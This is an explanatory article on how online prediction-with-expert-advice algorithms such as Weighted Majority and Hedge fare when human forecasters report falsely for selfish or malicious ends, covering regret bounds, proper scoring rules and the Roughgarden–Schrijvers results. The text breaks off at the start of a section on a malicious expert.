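# Robustness of online learning algorithms to strategic false reports from experts

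## Learning from expert advice, and why an expert might report falsely

In the machine learning problem of prediction with expert advice, a learner makes a long series of forecasts. It hears from several experts before each forecast and adjusts how much it trusts each expert as the outcomes come in. The theory took its present shape in the 1990s. Its central results show that, with a simple rule for adjusting trust, the learner does almost as well as its best expert without knowing in advance which one that is. These results take the experts' reports as given. But pollsters, weather services and paid advisers can find out how the learner scores them, and may discover that a false report benefits them more than a true one.

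A learner's update rule is the formula it uses to decide whom to trust next, based on past reports and outcomes. How much an expert can gain by misreporting, and how much the learner loses as a result, depend heavily on this rule.

### The protocol and the update rules

A website might publish a daily chance of rain by combining the predictions of K forecasters, giving more weight to those with better records. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) uses the similar example of FiveThirtyEight, an American site that weighted election pollsters by past performance, among other factors, and ran its simulations on the weighted average of their polls. Each round of the abstract problem runs as follows.

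1. Each expert i forms a private belief b, its probability that it will rain.
2. The expert sends the site a report p, which may or may not equal b.
3. The site makes its own forecast from the reports and the experts' current weights.
4. The outcome r arrives: 1 for rain, 0 for a dry day.
5. The site computes a loss ℓ(p, r) between 0 and 1 for each expert and updates the weights.

The absolute loss, |p − r|, and the quadratic loss, (p − r)², will recur. A report of 70% on a rainy day has an absolute loss of 0.3 and a quadratic loss of 0.09. The classical guarantees hold even if an adversary picks both the beliefs and the weather.

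Weighted Majority, which Littlestone and Warmuth published in 1994, starts every expert at weight 1 and after each round multiplies the weight by 1 − ηℓ, where ℓ is the expert's loss in that round. The learning rate η is at most one half and sets how much one bad day lowers an expert's weight. The site predicts "rain" or "dry", whichever has more weight behind it; an expert who reports a 70% chance of rain puts 70% of their weight on rain and the rest on dry. A randomised version picks between the two at random, with probabilities proportional to the weight on each side. Multiplicative weights uses the same update but divides each weight by the total, so that the normalised weights sum to 1 and can serve as the probabilities of following each expert.

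Hedge replaces the linear factor with an exponential one, so a weight w becomes w·exp(−ηℓ). In the version in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019), the learner draws one expert at random each round with probability proportional to its weight, suffers that expert's loss, and then updates every expert's weight. *Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert* (2019) uses "multiplicative weights" for the exponential update and "Prod" for the linear one, but here "multiplicative weights" always means the linear form.

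Three days with two forecasters, A and B, show the two updates at work. The loss is quadratic and η is 0.5.

| Day | Report of A | Report of B | Weather | Loss of A | Loss of B | Multiplicative weights (A, B) | Share of A | Hedge weights (A, B) | Share of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | rain | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.995, 0.820 | 54.8% | 0.995, 0.835 | 54.4% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | dry | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.677, 0.783 | 46.4% | 0.723, 0.799 | 47.5% |
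| 3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | rain | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.646, 0.685 | 48.5% | 0.691, 0.705 | 49.5% |

A leads after the first day but makes a confident mistake on the second. Over the three days, A loses 0.74 and B loses 0.70. A site that follows one forecaster at random each day, with probabilities equal to their shares of the weight at the start of that day, expects to lose about 0.752 in total under multiplicative weights and about 0.748 under Hedge. The linear factor in multiplicative weights always cuts a forecaster's weight slightly more than the exponential factor in Hedge, most noticeably when losses are large.

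### What the rules guarantee when experts are honest

The usual measure of performance is regret, which is the learner's total loss minus that of the best single expert in hindsight. In the table, the best expert is B, and multiplicative weights has a regret of about 0.05. A learner has "no regret" if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, so that its average regret per round goes to zero.

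The proof for multiplicative weights is short. Let W be the sum of the weights and L the site's expected loss in a given round, which equals the weighted average of the experts' losses. The update shrinks W by the factor 1 − ηL, and this is never more than exp(−ηL). After T rounds W is therefore at most K·exp(−ηM), where M is the site's total expected loss. But W cannot be smaller than the weight of the best expert alone. If that expert lost m in total, its weight is at least exp(−η(1 + η)m), because ln(1 − x) ≥ −x − x² for x up to one half. Putting the two bounds on W together gives

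M ≤ (1 + η)m + (ln K)/η.

Since m is at most T, the regret M − m is at most ηT + (ln K)/η, and choosing η = √(ln K / T) makes this bound 2√(T ln K). With ten experts, the bound is about 303 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.03 a round, and about 3,035 over a million rounds, or 0.003 a round. The analysis of Hedge in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* uses the same comparison between one expert's weight and the sum of all the weights.

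In general, these rules cannot guarantee regret of lower order than √(T ln K). Gravin, Peres and Sivan (2016), in *Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families*, showed that the worst-case regret of multiplicative weights is √(T ln K / 2). They also showed that tuning helps little, since a learner in this family that varies its learning rate over time, even at random, can still suffer at least two thirds of that regret. Some losses allow much lower regret. With quadratic loss, a site that runs Hedge and publishes a suitable aggregate of the reports, instead of following one expert at random, can keep its regret to order ln K however long it runs.

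Deterministic Weighted Majority has a weaker guarantee. It makes a wrong call only when at least half the weight lies on the wrong side, so the experts' weighted average absolute loss that day is at least one half. The site's loss is therefore at most twice the weighted average, and its total is at most 2(1 + η)m + 2(ln K)/η. The leading factor approaches 2 as the learning rate η shrinks. No deterministic rule that calls one side or the other can improve on a factor of 2 in general. Suppose one forecaster always says rain, another always says dry, and the weather each day is the opposite of the site's call. The site is wrong every day, but one of the two forecasters is wrong on at most half the days.

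### Hearing one expert at a time

So far the site has seen every forecaster's report. This is called full information. If the site can consult only one forecaster a day, it works under bandit feedback. The name comes from the "multi-armed bandit", a row of slot machines where the gambler learns a machine's payoff only by pulling its arm. Each option in such a problem is called an arm.

EXP3, an algorithm by Auer and colleagues, adapts Hedge to this case. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) describes Hedge as a subroutine in adversarial bandits, where the losses need not follow a fixed distribution. The learner doesn't see the losses of the experts it did not choose, so EXP3 uses estimates. If the learner picked expert i with probability π and saw loss ℓ, it enters ℓ/π for that expert and 0 for all the others. For example, an expert with a one-in-four chance of selection and a true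 loss of 0.2 receives an estimated loss of 0.8 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, which averages to 0.2. The estimate is correct on average but very noisy when π is small. Because of this noise, the regret of EXP3 is of order √(TK ln K), so with ten experts the bound is about three times the full-information one.

Upper confidence bound rules take a different route, and assume that each arm's rewards are independent draws from a distribution that stays the same. The learner computes an index for every arm and pulls the arm with the highest. In the basic version the index after t rounds is

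average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n),

where n counts how often the learner has pulled that arm. The second term is an exploration bonus. It is large for arms the learner hardly knows and shrinks as evidence accumulates. Take two arms after 1,000 rounds. The learner has pulled the first 950 times for an average reward of 0.6, and its index is about 0.72. It has pulled the second only 50 times for an average of 0.4, but the bonus lifts that index to about 0.93, so the learner tries the second arm again. There is no lottery here, as there is in EXP3, and an arm that knows the history can compute the next choice for itself.

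### Losses that reward honesty

An expert's incentive to report its belief truthfully depends first on the loss function. A loss function is proper if an expert minimises its expected loss, calculated under its own belief, by reporting that belief. It is strictly proper if every other report gives a higher expected loss.

The quadratic loss is strictly proper. An expert who believes b and reports p expects to lose

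b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p² = (p − b)² + b(1 − b).

Only the first term on the right depends on the report, and it vanishes exactly when p = b. Under absolute loss the same expert expects

b(1 − p) + (1 − b)p = b + p(1 − 2b).

Under absolute loss, the expected loss of an expert who believes an event has probability b and reports p is linear in p. It decreases with p if b is above one half and increases if b is below, so the best report is always 1 or 0, whichever is closer to b. A forecaster who believes there is a 30% chance of rain expects a loss of 0.42 from reporting 30% and only 0.30 from reporting 0%. Under quadratic loss, the expected losses are 0.21 for the honest report and 0.30 for 0%. Roughgarden and Schrijvers showed that Weighted Majority with absolute loss rewards extreme reports for this reason.

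A proper loss does not guarantee honest reports, because an expert in this setting cares about the weight the update rule computes from its loss. Under the linear update, the new weight is w(1 − ηℓ), so its expected value is highest when the expected loss is lowest. Quadratic loss therefore keeps an expert honest if it wants only a large weight before normalisation. Under Hedge, the new weight is w·exp(−ηℓ), and the report that minimises expected loss does not generally maximise expected weight. With quadratic loss and η = 0.5, a forecaster who believes in an 80% chance of rain maximises its expected Hedge weight by reporting about 85%.

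### Four motives for a false report

An expert may misreport to increase the weight the learner gives it, to be chosen more often, to keep reward for itself, or to harm the learner. These motives require different models, and a learning rule that is robust to one can fail against another.

Experts care about their weight as a form of reputation. FiveThirtyEight published its pollster ratings, and Roughgarden and Schrijvers point out that a pollster with a low rating can lose business. In their model, each expert tries to maximise its own unnormalised weight. The idea that experts might report strategically to gain weight is much older. *Optimal Reporting of Predictions* (Bayarri and DeGroot, 1989) studies a group of experts who each report a probability distribution over a finite set of values to a decision maker. The decision maker gives each expert a prior weight and updates it when the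 true value is known, and each expert chooses its report with the updated weight in mind. Bayarri and DeGroot worked out optimal reports under various assumptions about what an expert knows about its rivals and how it values weight, and identified the only utility functions under which honesty is always best.

Suppose the decision maker follows Bayes' rule, multiplying each expert's weight by the probability that expert gave to the value that occurred, and then normalises. The odds of one expert's weight against everyone else's combined are then its old weight times its reported probability, divided by a sum that depends only on the other experts' weights and reports. An expert who values the logarithm of these odds can ignore that sum and should maximise the expected logarithm of its own reported probability, which it does by reporting honestly. An expert who wants the highest expected weight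 may instead gain by misreporting. If its current weight is very small, its expected new weight is nearly linear in its report, so its best report lies at or near an extreme. Bayarri and DeGroot's analysis predates the work on low-regret learning and gives no guarantee on how well the decision maker predicts over many rounds.

An expert who wants to be chosen more often cares about its normalised weight, which is its share of the total. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, argue that this is the more realistic goal, because doubling every expert's weight doesn't change anyone's influence. Their examples include the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting team that gave its top 2% of forecasters the title "Superforecasters" and perks such as paid conference travel. When experts have this goal, quadratic loss no longer protects against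 false reports under the linear update, because an expert's share also depends on its rivals' losses, which vary with the weather. If all the rivals have said "dry", a rainy day shrinks the total weight and makes each unit a larger share of it, so the expert gains by overstating the chance of rain. Most of this work concerns myopic experts, who look only to the next round. Forward-looking experts, who may accept a loss now for influence later, are harder to keep honest.

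An arm in a bandit problem may report falsely to keep some of the reward for itself. Suppose the site sends its readers to one of several travel insurers each day and judges the insurers by the commission they pass back. An insurer can report falsely by holding back part of the commission, provided it passes on enough that the site keeps choosing it.

A malicious expert wants the learner to fail and values its own standing only as a means to that end. It might forecast well for months to gain weight with the learner, then use that weight to do damage with a few false reports. No proper loss can deter such an expert, because a good score is not its goal.

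### Wet bias, and regret against beliefs

The best-known real case of misreporting is "wet bias", the tendency of weather forecasts for the general public to overstate the chance of rain. Roughgarden and Schrijvers cite it as proof that experts do not always report what they believe. They describe forecasters who deliberately report a 5% chance of rain as 25% because people dislike being surprised by rain.

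The measurements behind the claim are solid, but the motive is less certain. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) compared 14 months of the American broadcaster's forecasts with rainfall records at 42 locations. When the channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained 5.5% of the time. Bickel and Kim suggest that software may have caused the discrepancy. The channel's meteorologists edited the verbal forecast, say from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", rather than the probabilities. A program then adjusted the probabilities to fit, apparently treating all those below 30% as much the same.

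*the weatherman is not a moron* (2012) links The Weather Channel's overstated rain forecasts to the demands of viewers, who mind unexpected rain more than unexpected sun. *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) gives a clearer case of deliberate misreporting. It found that the channel avoided forecasts of 50% because it believed viewers would read them as an admission of ignorance, and that this made its forecasts worse. The paper's data, from 2008 to 2010, no longer show a general bias towards rain. In the cooler months the average forecast was 20.8% and it rained 21.6% of the time, though an average like this can hide overstatement at low probabilities.

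More recent figures on British apps are harder to interpret. Which?'s *What a rain cloud really means on weather apps* describes tests at the University of Reading in which apps rated rain more likely than not 17% of the time, while it rained 12% of the time. Honest forecasts could produce that gap. If an app gives a 60% chance of rain on 17 days in a hundred, it should rain on only about ten of those days.

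In all these cases, the forecasters were judged by an audience rather than by an update rule. These cases show that forecasters with something to gain besides accuracy may distort their forecasts, but they don't show how large the effect would be on a site that weights forecasters by their scores.

Shaded reports also expose a gap in the classical guarantees. Suppose every forecaster on the site correctly believes that the chance of rain is 5%, but reports 20%. Under quadratic loss, each has an expected loss of 0.07 a day, compared with 0.0475 for an honest report. The site has only these reports to use, so its expected loss is also 0.07, and its regret is zero because it does exactly as well as the best forecaster's reports. But it expects to lose 0.0225 more each day than it would if it had the forecasters' true beliefs, or 225 more over 10,000 such days, and no choice of learning rate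 reduces this difference.

Belief regret captures this loss. It is the learner's total loss minus the loss the best expert would have had if it had reported its beliefs. Roughgarden and Schrijvers use true beliefs as their benchmark throughout, and call guarantees about reported losses "not immediately meaningful". Belief regret can be smaller than regret measured against the reports, because an expert with poor judgement can accidentally improve its forecast by misreporting.

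Researchers call an update rule incentive-compatible, or truthful, if reporting the true belief is always a best strategy for the expert. Freeman and colleagues require this to hold whatever the other experts report and whatever has happened before. Under such a rule, experts don't need to second-guess the algorithm or one another. If they do report truthfully, their reports equal their beliefs, so any bound on ordinary regret is also a bound on belief regret.

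## 2017: selfish experts under Weighted Majority

As far as Roughgarden and Schrijvers knew in 2017, no one had studied how well the guarantees of online prediction hold when experts care about their own weights. The experts in their model are selfish but not hostile. Each wants a large weight in the next round and does not care how accurate the combined forecast is, so any damage to the forecast is a side effect.

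The site in their model keeps an unnormalised weight for each expert. After each round it multiplies the weight by a factor f(p, r), which may be any positive function of the expert's own report p and the outcome r. Standard Weighted Majority uses f(p, r) = 1 − ηℓ(p, r). An expert with belief b and current weight w chooses the report that maximises its expected new weight,

w·[b·f(p, 1) + (1 − b)·f(p, 0)].

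An expert's current weight multiplies f whatever the expert reports, so it does not affect which report is best. The other experts' reports do not affect this either, because they do not enter f. To choose its best report, an expert in this model needs to know only f and its own belief.

### Truthful updates and proper scoring rules

A scoring rule gives a forecaster points S(p, r) for a report p once the outcome r is known. It is a loss with the sign reversed, and it is proper or strictly proper when the corresponding loss is.

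Roughgarden and Schrijvers proved that an update is truthful exactly when f is a proper scoring rule. An update is truthful if, for every b, the report p = b maximises the expression above. Dividing that expression by the positive weight w leaves b·f(p, 1) + (1 − b)·f(p, 0), and f is by definition a proper scoring rule when p = b maximises this for every b. Requiring the maximum to be unique gives the same equivalence between strictly truthful updates and strictly proper scoring rules.

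This result lets designers of truthful updates choose from the many proper scoring rules that statisticians have studied since the 1950s. The only restriction is that weights must stay positive. This excludes the logarithmic score, which falls without limit as the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome approaches zero. Any bounded proper score works, because it can be multiplied by a positive number and shifted by a constant to keep weights positive without changing any expert's best report.

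With quadratic loss, the standard update rewards experts for reporting their true beliefs, because the factor 1 − η(p − r)² is a rescaled Brier score, which is a proper scoring rule. A site that follows one expert at random under this update, and is itself judged by quadratic loss, therefore keeps its belief regret below the classical 2√(T ln K). *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* (Mortazavi, Lin and Mehta, 2024) points out that Hedge does not always make truthful reporting an expert's best choice.

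Honest reporting is also optimal when forecasters collude. Suppose several forecasters agree to share their future income and pay one another for useful lies. The group's total expected weight is a sum with one term per member, and each term depends only on that member's report and belief. No member can raise another's weight, so they have no reason to pay for lies, and the sum is largest when each member reports honestly. The members' weights are correlated because they all forecast the same weather, but the expectation of a sum equals the sum of the expectations even when the terms are correlated. Roughgarden and Schrijvers call this surprising, since comparable results for auctions fail when bidders collude.

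Honest reporting today also maximises an expert's expected weight on any future date, provided the expert regards the days as independent. Its weight after a hundred days is its starting weight times a hundred daily factors, and today's report affects only one of them. Both properties depend on the weights being unnormalised.

### Absolute loss and the forecaster who believes 49%

The rest of the 2017 paper concerns absolute loss. Roughgarden and Schrijvers justify this choice by noting that FiveThirtyEight at the time rated pollsters mainly by absolute error. An anonymous reviewer for NIPS 2017, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, objected that FiveThirtyEight was comparing a poll's vote share with the actual vote share, and neither is the probability of an event. Under absolute loss, a forecaster's best report is the median of their belief. That median is informative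 for a vote share, where it might be 52%, but for an outcome that can only be 0 or 1, the median is also 0 or 1, so an uncertain forecaster does best by reporting 0 or 1 instead of their true probability.

The reviewer also objected that one should never score forecasters by a loss that invites misreporting. That is good advice for scoring experts, but absolute loss can still be a sensible measure of the site's performance. If the site must call "rain" or "dry" and calls rain with probability p, it is wrong with probability |p − r|, so its total absolute loss is its expected number of wrong calls. The question is whether any scoring method that does not invite misreporting by the experts can keep this loss close to the best expert's.

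In the paper's example, one expert believes the chance of rain is 49% and another is certain of rain. Because absolute loss rewards extreme reports, the first expert reports 0% to a site that uses the standard update, while the second honestly reports 100%. With equal weights, the reports average 50%, so the site has to break a tie even though the experts' true beliefs average 74.5% and clearly favor rain.

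With η = 0.5, this raises the expert's expected factor only slightly, from 0.7501 to 0.755. Rounding a belief to 0 or 1 gains an expert at most η/8 of its weight in a round, and it gains that much only for beliefs of 25% and 75%. A forecaster with a mild dislike of lying might pass up the gain on a single day, but the gains compound over thousands of days, and the experts in this model have no aversion to lying.

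### Why the standard rule loses four times as much

With honest experts, deterministic Weighted Majority loses at most about twice as much as the best expert over a long run. Roughgarden and Schrijvers showed that selfish experts can raise this factor to 4.

Their construction needs two experts. Expert A reports 0 every day and expert B reports 1. The weather is always the opposite of the site's prediction, so the site is wrong on all T days. Exactly one expert is wrong each day, so the better one is wrong on at most half the days.

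The construction then assigns beliefs that fit these reports. On rainy days, A believes the chance of rain is just under one half, and B is certain of rain. On dry days, A is certain of dry weather, and B believes the chance of rain is just over one half. Rounding these beliefs gives the reports the site received. An expert's true loss is about 0.5 on days when its report was wrong, because its belief was close to one half, and zero on days when its report was right. The better expert's total true loss is about T/4, against T for the site.

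If the experts had honestly reported the same beliefs about the same weather, the average report would have been about 75% on rainy days and about 25% on dry ones, and the site would have made no mistakes.

The factor is at most 4. If an expert rounds a belief to the wrong side, its reported loss is 1 and its true loss is at least one half, so rounding at most doubles a loss. The classical guarantee limits the site's loss to twice the best reported loss, which is at most four times the best true loss. For the randomised version, the classical factor is 1, so the same argument gives 2. The two-expert construction shows that this factor is also exact, because the heavier expert is wrong every day and the site's expected daily loss is therefore at least one half.

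### Two truthful replacements

Roughgarden and Schrijvers looked for proper scoring rules that would do better under absolute loss. For a site that always calls one side or the other, they chose the spherical rule. If q is the probability that an expert's report gave to the outcome that occurred, the expert's weight is multiplied by

1 − η(1 − q / √(p² + (1 − p)²)).

The name comes from dividing by the square root, which is the length of the vector (p, 1 − p), so that every report lies on a circle of radius 1. An expert's expected score is the dot product of its belief vector (b, 1 − b) and this scaled report, which is greatest when the two point in the same direction. That happens only at p = b, so the rule is strictly proper. With η = 0.5 again, the expert who believes 49% now has an expected factor of about 0.854 if it is honest and 0.755 if it reports 0.

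The guarantee follows the classical proof, which compares the best expert's weight with the sum of all the weights. When the site makes a wrong call, at most half the weight was on the side that occurred. The square root is never less than 1/√2, so no expert's score exceeds √2·q. The total weight therefore shrinks by at least a factor of 1 − η(1 − √2/2), or about 1 − 0.293η. The square root is also never more than 1, which means that an expert with absolute loss s keeps at least 1 − ηs of its weight, as under the standard rule. Since the total cannot fall below the weight of the best expert, whose total loss is m,

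M ≤ (2 + √2)·[(1 + η)m + (ln K)/η].

Over a long run with a small learning rate, the site loses at most 3.41 times as much as the best expert. The same proof gives a factor of 4 for the quadratic update, which is no better than the bound for the rule that gives experts an incentive to lie.

For a randomised site, Roughgarden and Schrijvers returned to the quadratic update, which they write as the Brier score, and changed how the site makes its prediction. Plain randomisation causes a problem when the experts are confident and right. If everyone reports 99% and it rains, the site's expected loss is 0.01, but each expert's weight falls by only 0.0001η. The site can accumulate many such losses while the weights hardly change, and the proof works only if the weights reflect those losses.

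The remedy is to use two cut-offs. The site takes the weighted average of the reports and calls "dry" with certainty if it is at most 0.382 and "rain" with certainty if it is above 0.618. In between, it calls rain with a probability equal to the average. If a call made with certainty is wrong, the experts' average absolute loss was at least 0.618. Their average quadratic loss was then at least 0.618², or 0.382, so the total weight shrinks by at least 0.382η for a loss of 1. If the site randomises, its expected loss L is at least 0.382, and the total weight shrinks by at least ηL², which is at least 0.382ηL. Both cases give the same ratio of loss to lost weight, 1/0.382, or about 2.62. The cut-off is the number θ for which (1 − θ)² = θ, and raising or lowering it would worsen one of the two cases.

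The truthful rule's factor of 2.62 is worse than the factor of 2 for the standard randomised rule with experts who round their beliefs. Based on worst-case guarantees, a randomised site therefore has no reason to prefer the truthful rule. But the 2.62 bound may well be too pessimistic, since no one has exhibited a case where the truthful rule loses 2.62 times as much as the best expert.

### The scoring rule gap

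Roughgarden and Schrijvers proved that no scoring rule can bring a deterministic site back to the classical factor of 2 if honesty must be the only best report. The obstacle is a quantity they call the scoring rule gap.

The gap γ of a scoring rule is the score of a 50% report minus one half. It is defined for rules that treat rain and dry weather alike, scaled so that a report of 0% or 100% scores 1 when right and 0 when wrong. Absolute loss has a gap of zero. A strictly proper rule must have a positive gap, because a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 50% expects to score one half by reporting 0% or 100%, and must expect to score more by reporting 50%. The gap is 0.25 for the quadratic rule and about 0.207 for the spherical rule.

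A positive gap means an expert who always predicts 50% keeps more weight than one who is certain every day and right half the time, although both have the same absolute loss. The proof of the lower bound uses this difference in a construction with three experts and two phases.

| Phase | Report of A | Report of B | Report of C | Weather | Site's loss per day | A's average loss per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
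| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | opposite of the site's call | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | always dry | 1 while C outweighs A | 0 |

During phase 1, C doesn't affect the site's forecast. The site follows A and B in turn, and each is wrong when followed. All three experts finish the phase with the same absolute loss, but C loses weight more slowly, by about (0.5 − γ)η a day compared with 0.5η for A. In phase 2, C predicts rain with certainty every day and is always wrong, A is always right, and B is neutral. The site follows C until A's weight overtakes C's.

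With the spherical rule, η = 0.01 and 1,000 days of phase 1, C enters phase 2 with a weight of 0.053 and A with 0.0066. In the paper's proof, phase 2 lasts one day for every ten of phase 1. After 100 days of phase 2, the site has lost 1,100 and A has lost 500, a ratio of 2.2, which is the published lower bound. The bound for the quadratic rule is 2.25. The proof ends phase 2 while C is still ahead. In this example the site keeps following C for 209 days of phase 2, and the ratio rises to about 2.42. As the learning rate shrinks, the ratio approaches 2 + 2γ, which is 2.41 for the spherical rule and 2.5 for the quadratic rule. The true worst-case ratio for the spherical rule is therefore between 2.41 and 3.41.

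Rules that treat rain and dry weather differently fail for another reason. Suppose a rule punishes a confident mistake about rain less than a confident mistake about dry weather. Two experts who always report opposite outcomes with certainty, and are wrong equally often, will then have increasingly different weights. Eventually the expert with more mistakes still has the larger weight, and the site follows its next wrong report. The number of days this takes does not depend on the learning rate, so updating the weights more slowly does not prevent the failure.

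### Could a rule that tolerates lies do better?

Theorists usually answer this kind of question with the revelation principle. Given a rule under which experts lie, one builds a second rule that takes their beliefs as input, computes what each expert would have reported under the first rule, and applies the first rule to those reports. The experts then have no reason to lie, because the second rule already uses the reports that serve them best, and the site performs exactly as before. Any limit on truthful rules would then apply to all rules.

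The shortcut fails here because a report both determines the expert's next weight and enters the average from which the site makes today's call. In the earlier example, two experts believe the chance of rain is 49% and 100%. A truthful copy of standard Weighted Majority can update their weights as if they had reported 0% and 100%. But the limits above apply to sites that average the reports they receive. Such a site would average 49% and 100% and call rain, whereas the original had a tie, so the calls differ even though the weights match. The revelation principle therefore doesn't rule out that a rule that invites lies could make better calls than any truthful one.

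Roughgarden and Schrijvers gave a direct proof based on the function that maps an expert's belief to the report they would make. If this function is not strictly increasing, beliefs of 10% and 40%, for instance, might lead to the same report. The proof then uses an expert who believes 10% on dry days and 40% on rainy ones. The site receives the same report on both kinds of day, and adding one other expert is enough to push its loss to more than 2.3 times that of the better expert. If the function is continuous and strictly increasing, but some belief other than 50% leads to a report of 50%, then an expert can believe dry weather is likelier and report that rain is, or the reverse. A single such expert can mislead the site every day. For other continuous, strictly increasing functions, the proof adapts the constructions for truthful rules. It leaves out only rules for which the function is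 strictly increasing but discontinuous.

The result also applies to randomised sites, but with half the ratio. On every day when the deterministic site is wrong, at least half of the weight is on wrong reports, so a randomised site's expected loss is at least one half. A ratio above 2 for the deterministic site therefore implies a ratio above 1 for the randomised one, and the randomised site's regret grows in proportion to the number of days. Under the quadratic update, it loses about 0.1 a day more than the best expert in the three-expert construction, however long it runs.

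This is the paper's best-known conclusion: with selfish experts and absolute loss, no natural randomised rule has vanishing regret. It holds under several conditions.

- The site is judged by its absolute loss, measured against the experts' true beliefs.
- Each expert maximises its expected unnormalised weight in the next round.
- The update multiplies each weight by a factor that depends only on that expert's report and the outcome, and the site bases its call on the weighted average of the reports.
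- The update is either strictly truthful, or leads to best reports that vary continuously with belief or fail to rise strictly with it.

Mortazavi and colleagues describe these restrictions as mild. The restrictions leave room for other designs, such as updates that compare one expert with the rest.

The table gives the long-run factors for the main rules, as multiples of the best expert's true absolute loss when the learning rate is small.

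| Site's call | Update | Experts' reports | Never worse than | Can be as bad as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Absolute loss | Rounded to 0 or 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Deterministic | Spherical | Honest | 3.41 | 2.41 |
| Randomised | Absolute loss | Rounded to 0 or 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Randomised with cut-offs | Quadratic loss | Honest | 2.62 | 1.25 |

### A simulation with ten experts

All of these factors come from weather designed to hurt the site. To see how the rules behave under less hostile conditions, Roughgarden and Schrijvers simulated ten experts with a hidden Markov model. Each expert is in either a good or a bad state, which is unobserved, and has a one-in-ten chance of switching each day. A coin toss decides each day's weather. In the good state, an expert's belief is off by about 0.2 on average. In the bad state, the expert believes the wrong outcome has a probability anywhere between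 50% and 100%.

The simulation compared the standard update, under which the experts rounded their beliefs, with three truthful ones: the quadratic rule, the spherical rule and a rule from the beta family. The sites randomised without cut-offs and used η = 0.01, and the results are averages over 30 runs. After 2,000 rounds the truthful rules had lost less than 1.05 times as much as the best expert, and after 10,000 rounds about 1.02 times. The standard rule levelled off between 1.15 and 1.2. By 200,000 rounds the ratios were about 1.003 for the truthful rules and 1.14 for the standard one. Roughgarden and Schrijvers report an even larger difference for deterministic sites, and similar results when they changed the switching probabilities or the beliefs in the bad state.

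They conclude that honest reports seem to matter more than the choice of truthful rule. The simulation is better evidence for the value of honest reports than for the claim that the choice of rule matters less. All ten experts follow the same random process, so over 200,000 rounds their average losses are nearly identical, at about 0.474 a day. A site that always gave them equal weight would also finish within about 1% of the best expert. The three truthful rules could hardly have produced different results, because there was almost nothing to learn about which experts were better.

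The standard rule's figure of 1.14 is the ratio of an expert's average loss with rounding, about 0.541, to its average loss without rounding, 0.474. The simulation thus measures how much information rounding destroys under one particular distribution of beliefs. This harm is real, requires no adversary, and doesn't go away with time. But the simulation can't show how often real forecasters hold beliefs that lose accuracy when rounded, or whether they would round at all, since the program made its simulated experts round.

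### Whether experts want weight

The reviewers accepted the mathematics but were less convinced that experts would want a large weight. One NIPS reviewer found this odd because a site could occasionally publish meaningless weights and still have no regret, or make its forecasts without computing weights at all. The same reviewer found the FiveThirtyEight example compelling, and FiveThirtyEight's published ratings partly answer the objection.

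Another reviewer asked what happens if an expert values some increasing function of its weight. The equivalence with proper scoring rules then no longer holds in general. Suppose a risk-averse expert wants to maximize the expected logarithm of its weight and believes the chance of rain is 80%. Under the quadratic update with η = 0.5, its best report is about 75%. This report lowers its expected weight, but the expert loses less weight if the day is dry.

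Freeman and colleagues raised the most serious objection, that reputation is relative. Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, likewise assume that experts want to be selected, and call the difference from the 2017 model slight but important. With this motive, the linear update no longer keeps an individual expert honest, even under quadratic loss. It also no longer protects against collusion, as one of the NIPS reviewers suspected it might not.

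Earlier work in economics gave reasons to expect this kind of difficulty. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) studies an expert who wants to seem well informed, and whose reputation depends on both its report and the actual outcome. Such an expert typically does not want to reveal what it knows, and in equilibrium it can credibly communicate only part of it. The same holds when experts care about their reputation relative to others. The site in the 2017 model has an advantage over the audience in the 2006 model, because it can commit in advance to a formula that rewards honesty. However, Roughgarden and Schrijvers had found such formulas only for experts who care about absolute weight, and their conference poster lists the incentives of experts who care about relative weight as an open problem.

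## 2018–2020: malicious experts against multiplicative weights

A suitable scoring rule could give the selfish experts of the 2017 model an incentive to report honestly, because they wanted weight for its own sake. A malicious expert wants weight only so that its false reports do more harm. Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System with a Malicious Expert*, studied the smallest case, with one honest expert and one malicious one.

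Truong and Kiyavash posed the problem in 2013 and solved it with others in 2018 for a learner judged by logarithmic loss. Under that loss, the attacker should lie every time, because the harm from a lie far outweighs the resulting loss of credibility. Under absolute loss, a single lie does limited harm, so the attacker has to choose when to lie.

### The two-expert model

Suppose both forecasters on the weather site call either "rain" or "dry" each day. The honest one is right with probability μ, independently from day to day. The attacker knows the day's weather in advance, as well as μ and the site's update rule, and chooses whether to tell the truth. The site publishes the weighted average of the two calls as its chance of rain and incurs the absolute loss. It then multiplies the weight of any forecaster who was wrong by a fixed number ε between 0 and 1. Since every forecaster's loss is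 0 or 1, the linear and exponential updates both take this form, with ε = 1 − η under multiplicative weights and ε = exp(−η) under Hedge.

Let ρ be the attacker's share of the weight. If the attacker lies, the site loses 1 when the honest forecaster is also wrong and ρ when the honest forecaster is right, so its expected loss is 1 − μ + μρ. If the attacker tells the truth, the site loses 1 − ρ when the honest forecaster is wrong and nothing otherwise, so its expected loss is (1 − μ)(1 − ρ). The immediate expected loss is therefore higher by exactly ρ when the attacker lies.

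The shares change only on days when the forecasters disagree. A lie that the honest forecaster contradicts cuts the attacker's share from ρ to

g(ρ) = ερ / (ερ + 1 − ρ),

and a true call on a day when the honest forecaster is wrong moves the share up by the same step in reverse.

The table shows two attackers over six days, with ε = 0.5 and equal starting weights. They behave identically except on day 3, when attacker X tells the truth and attacker Y lies.

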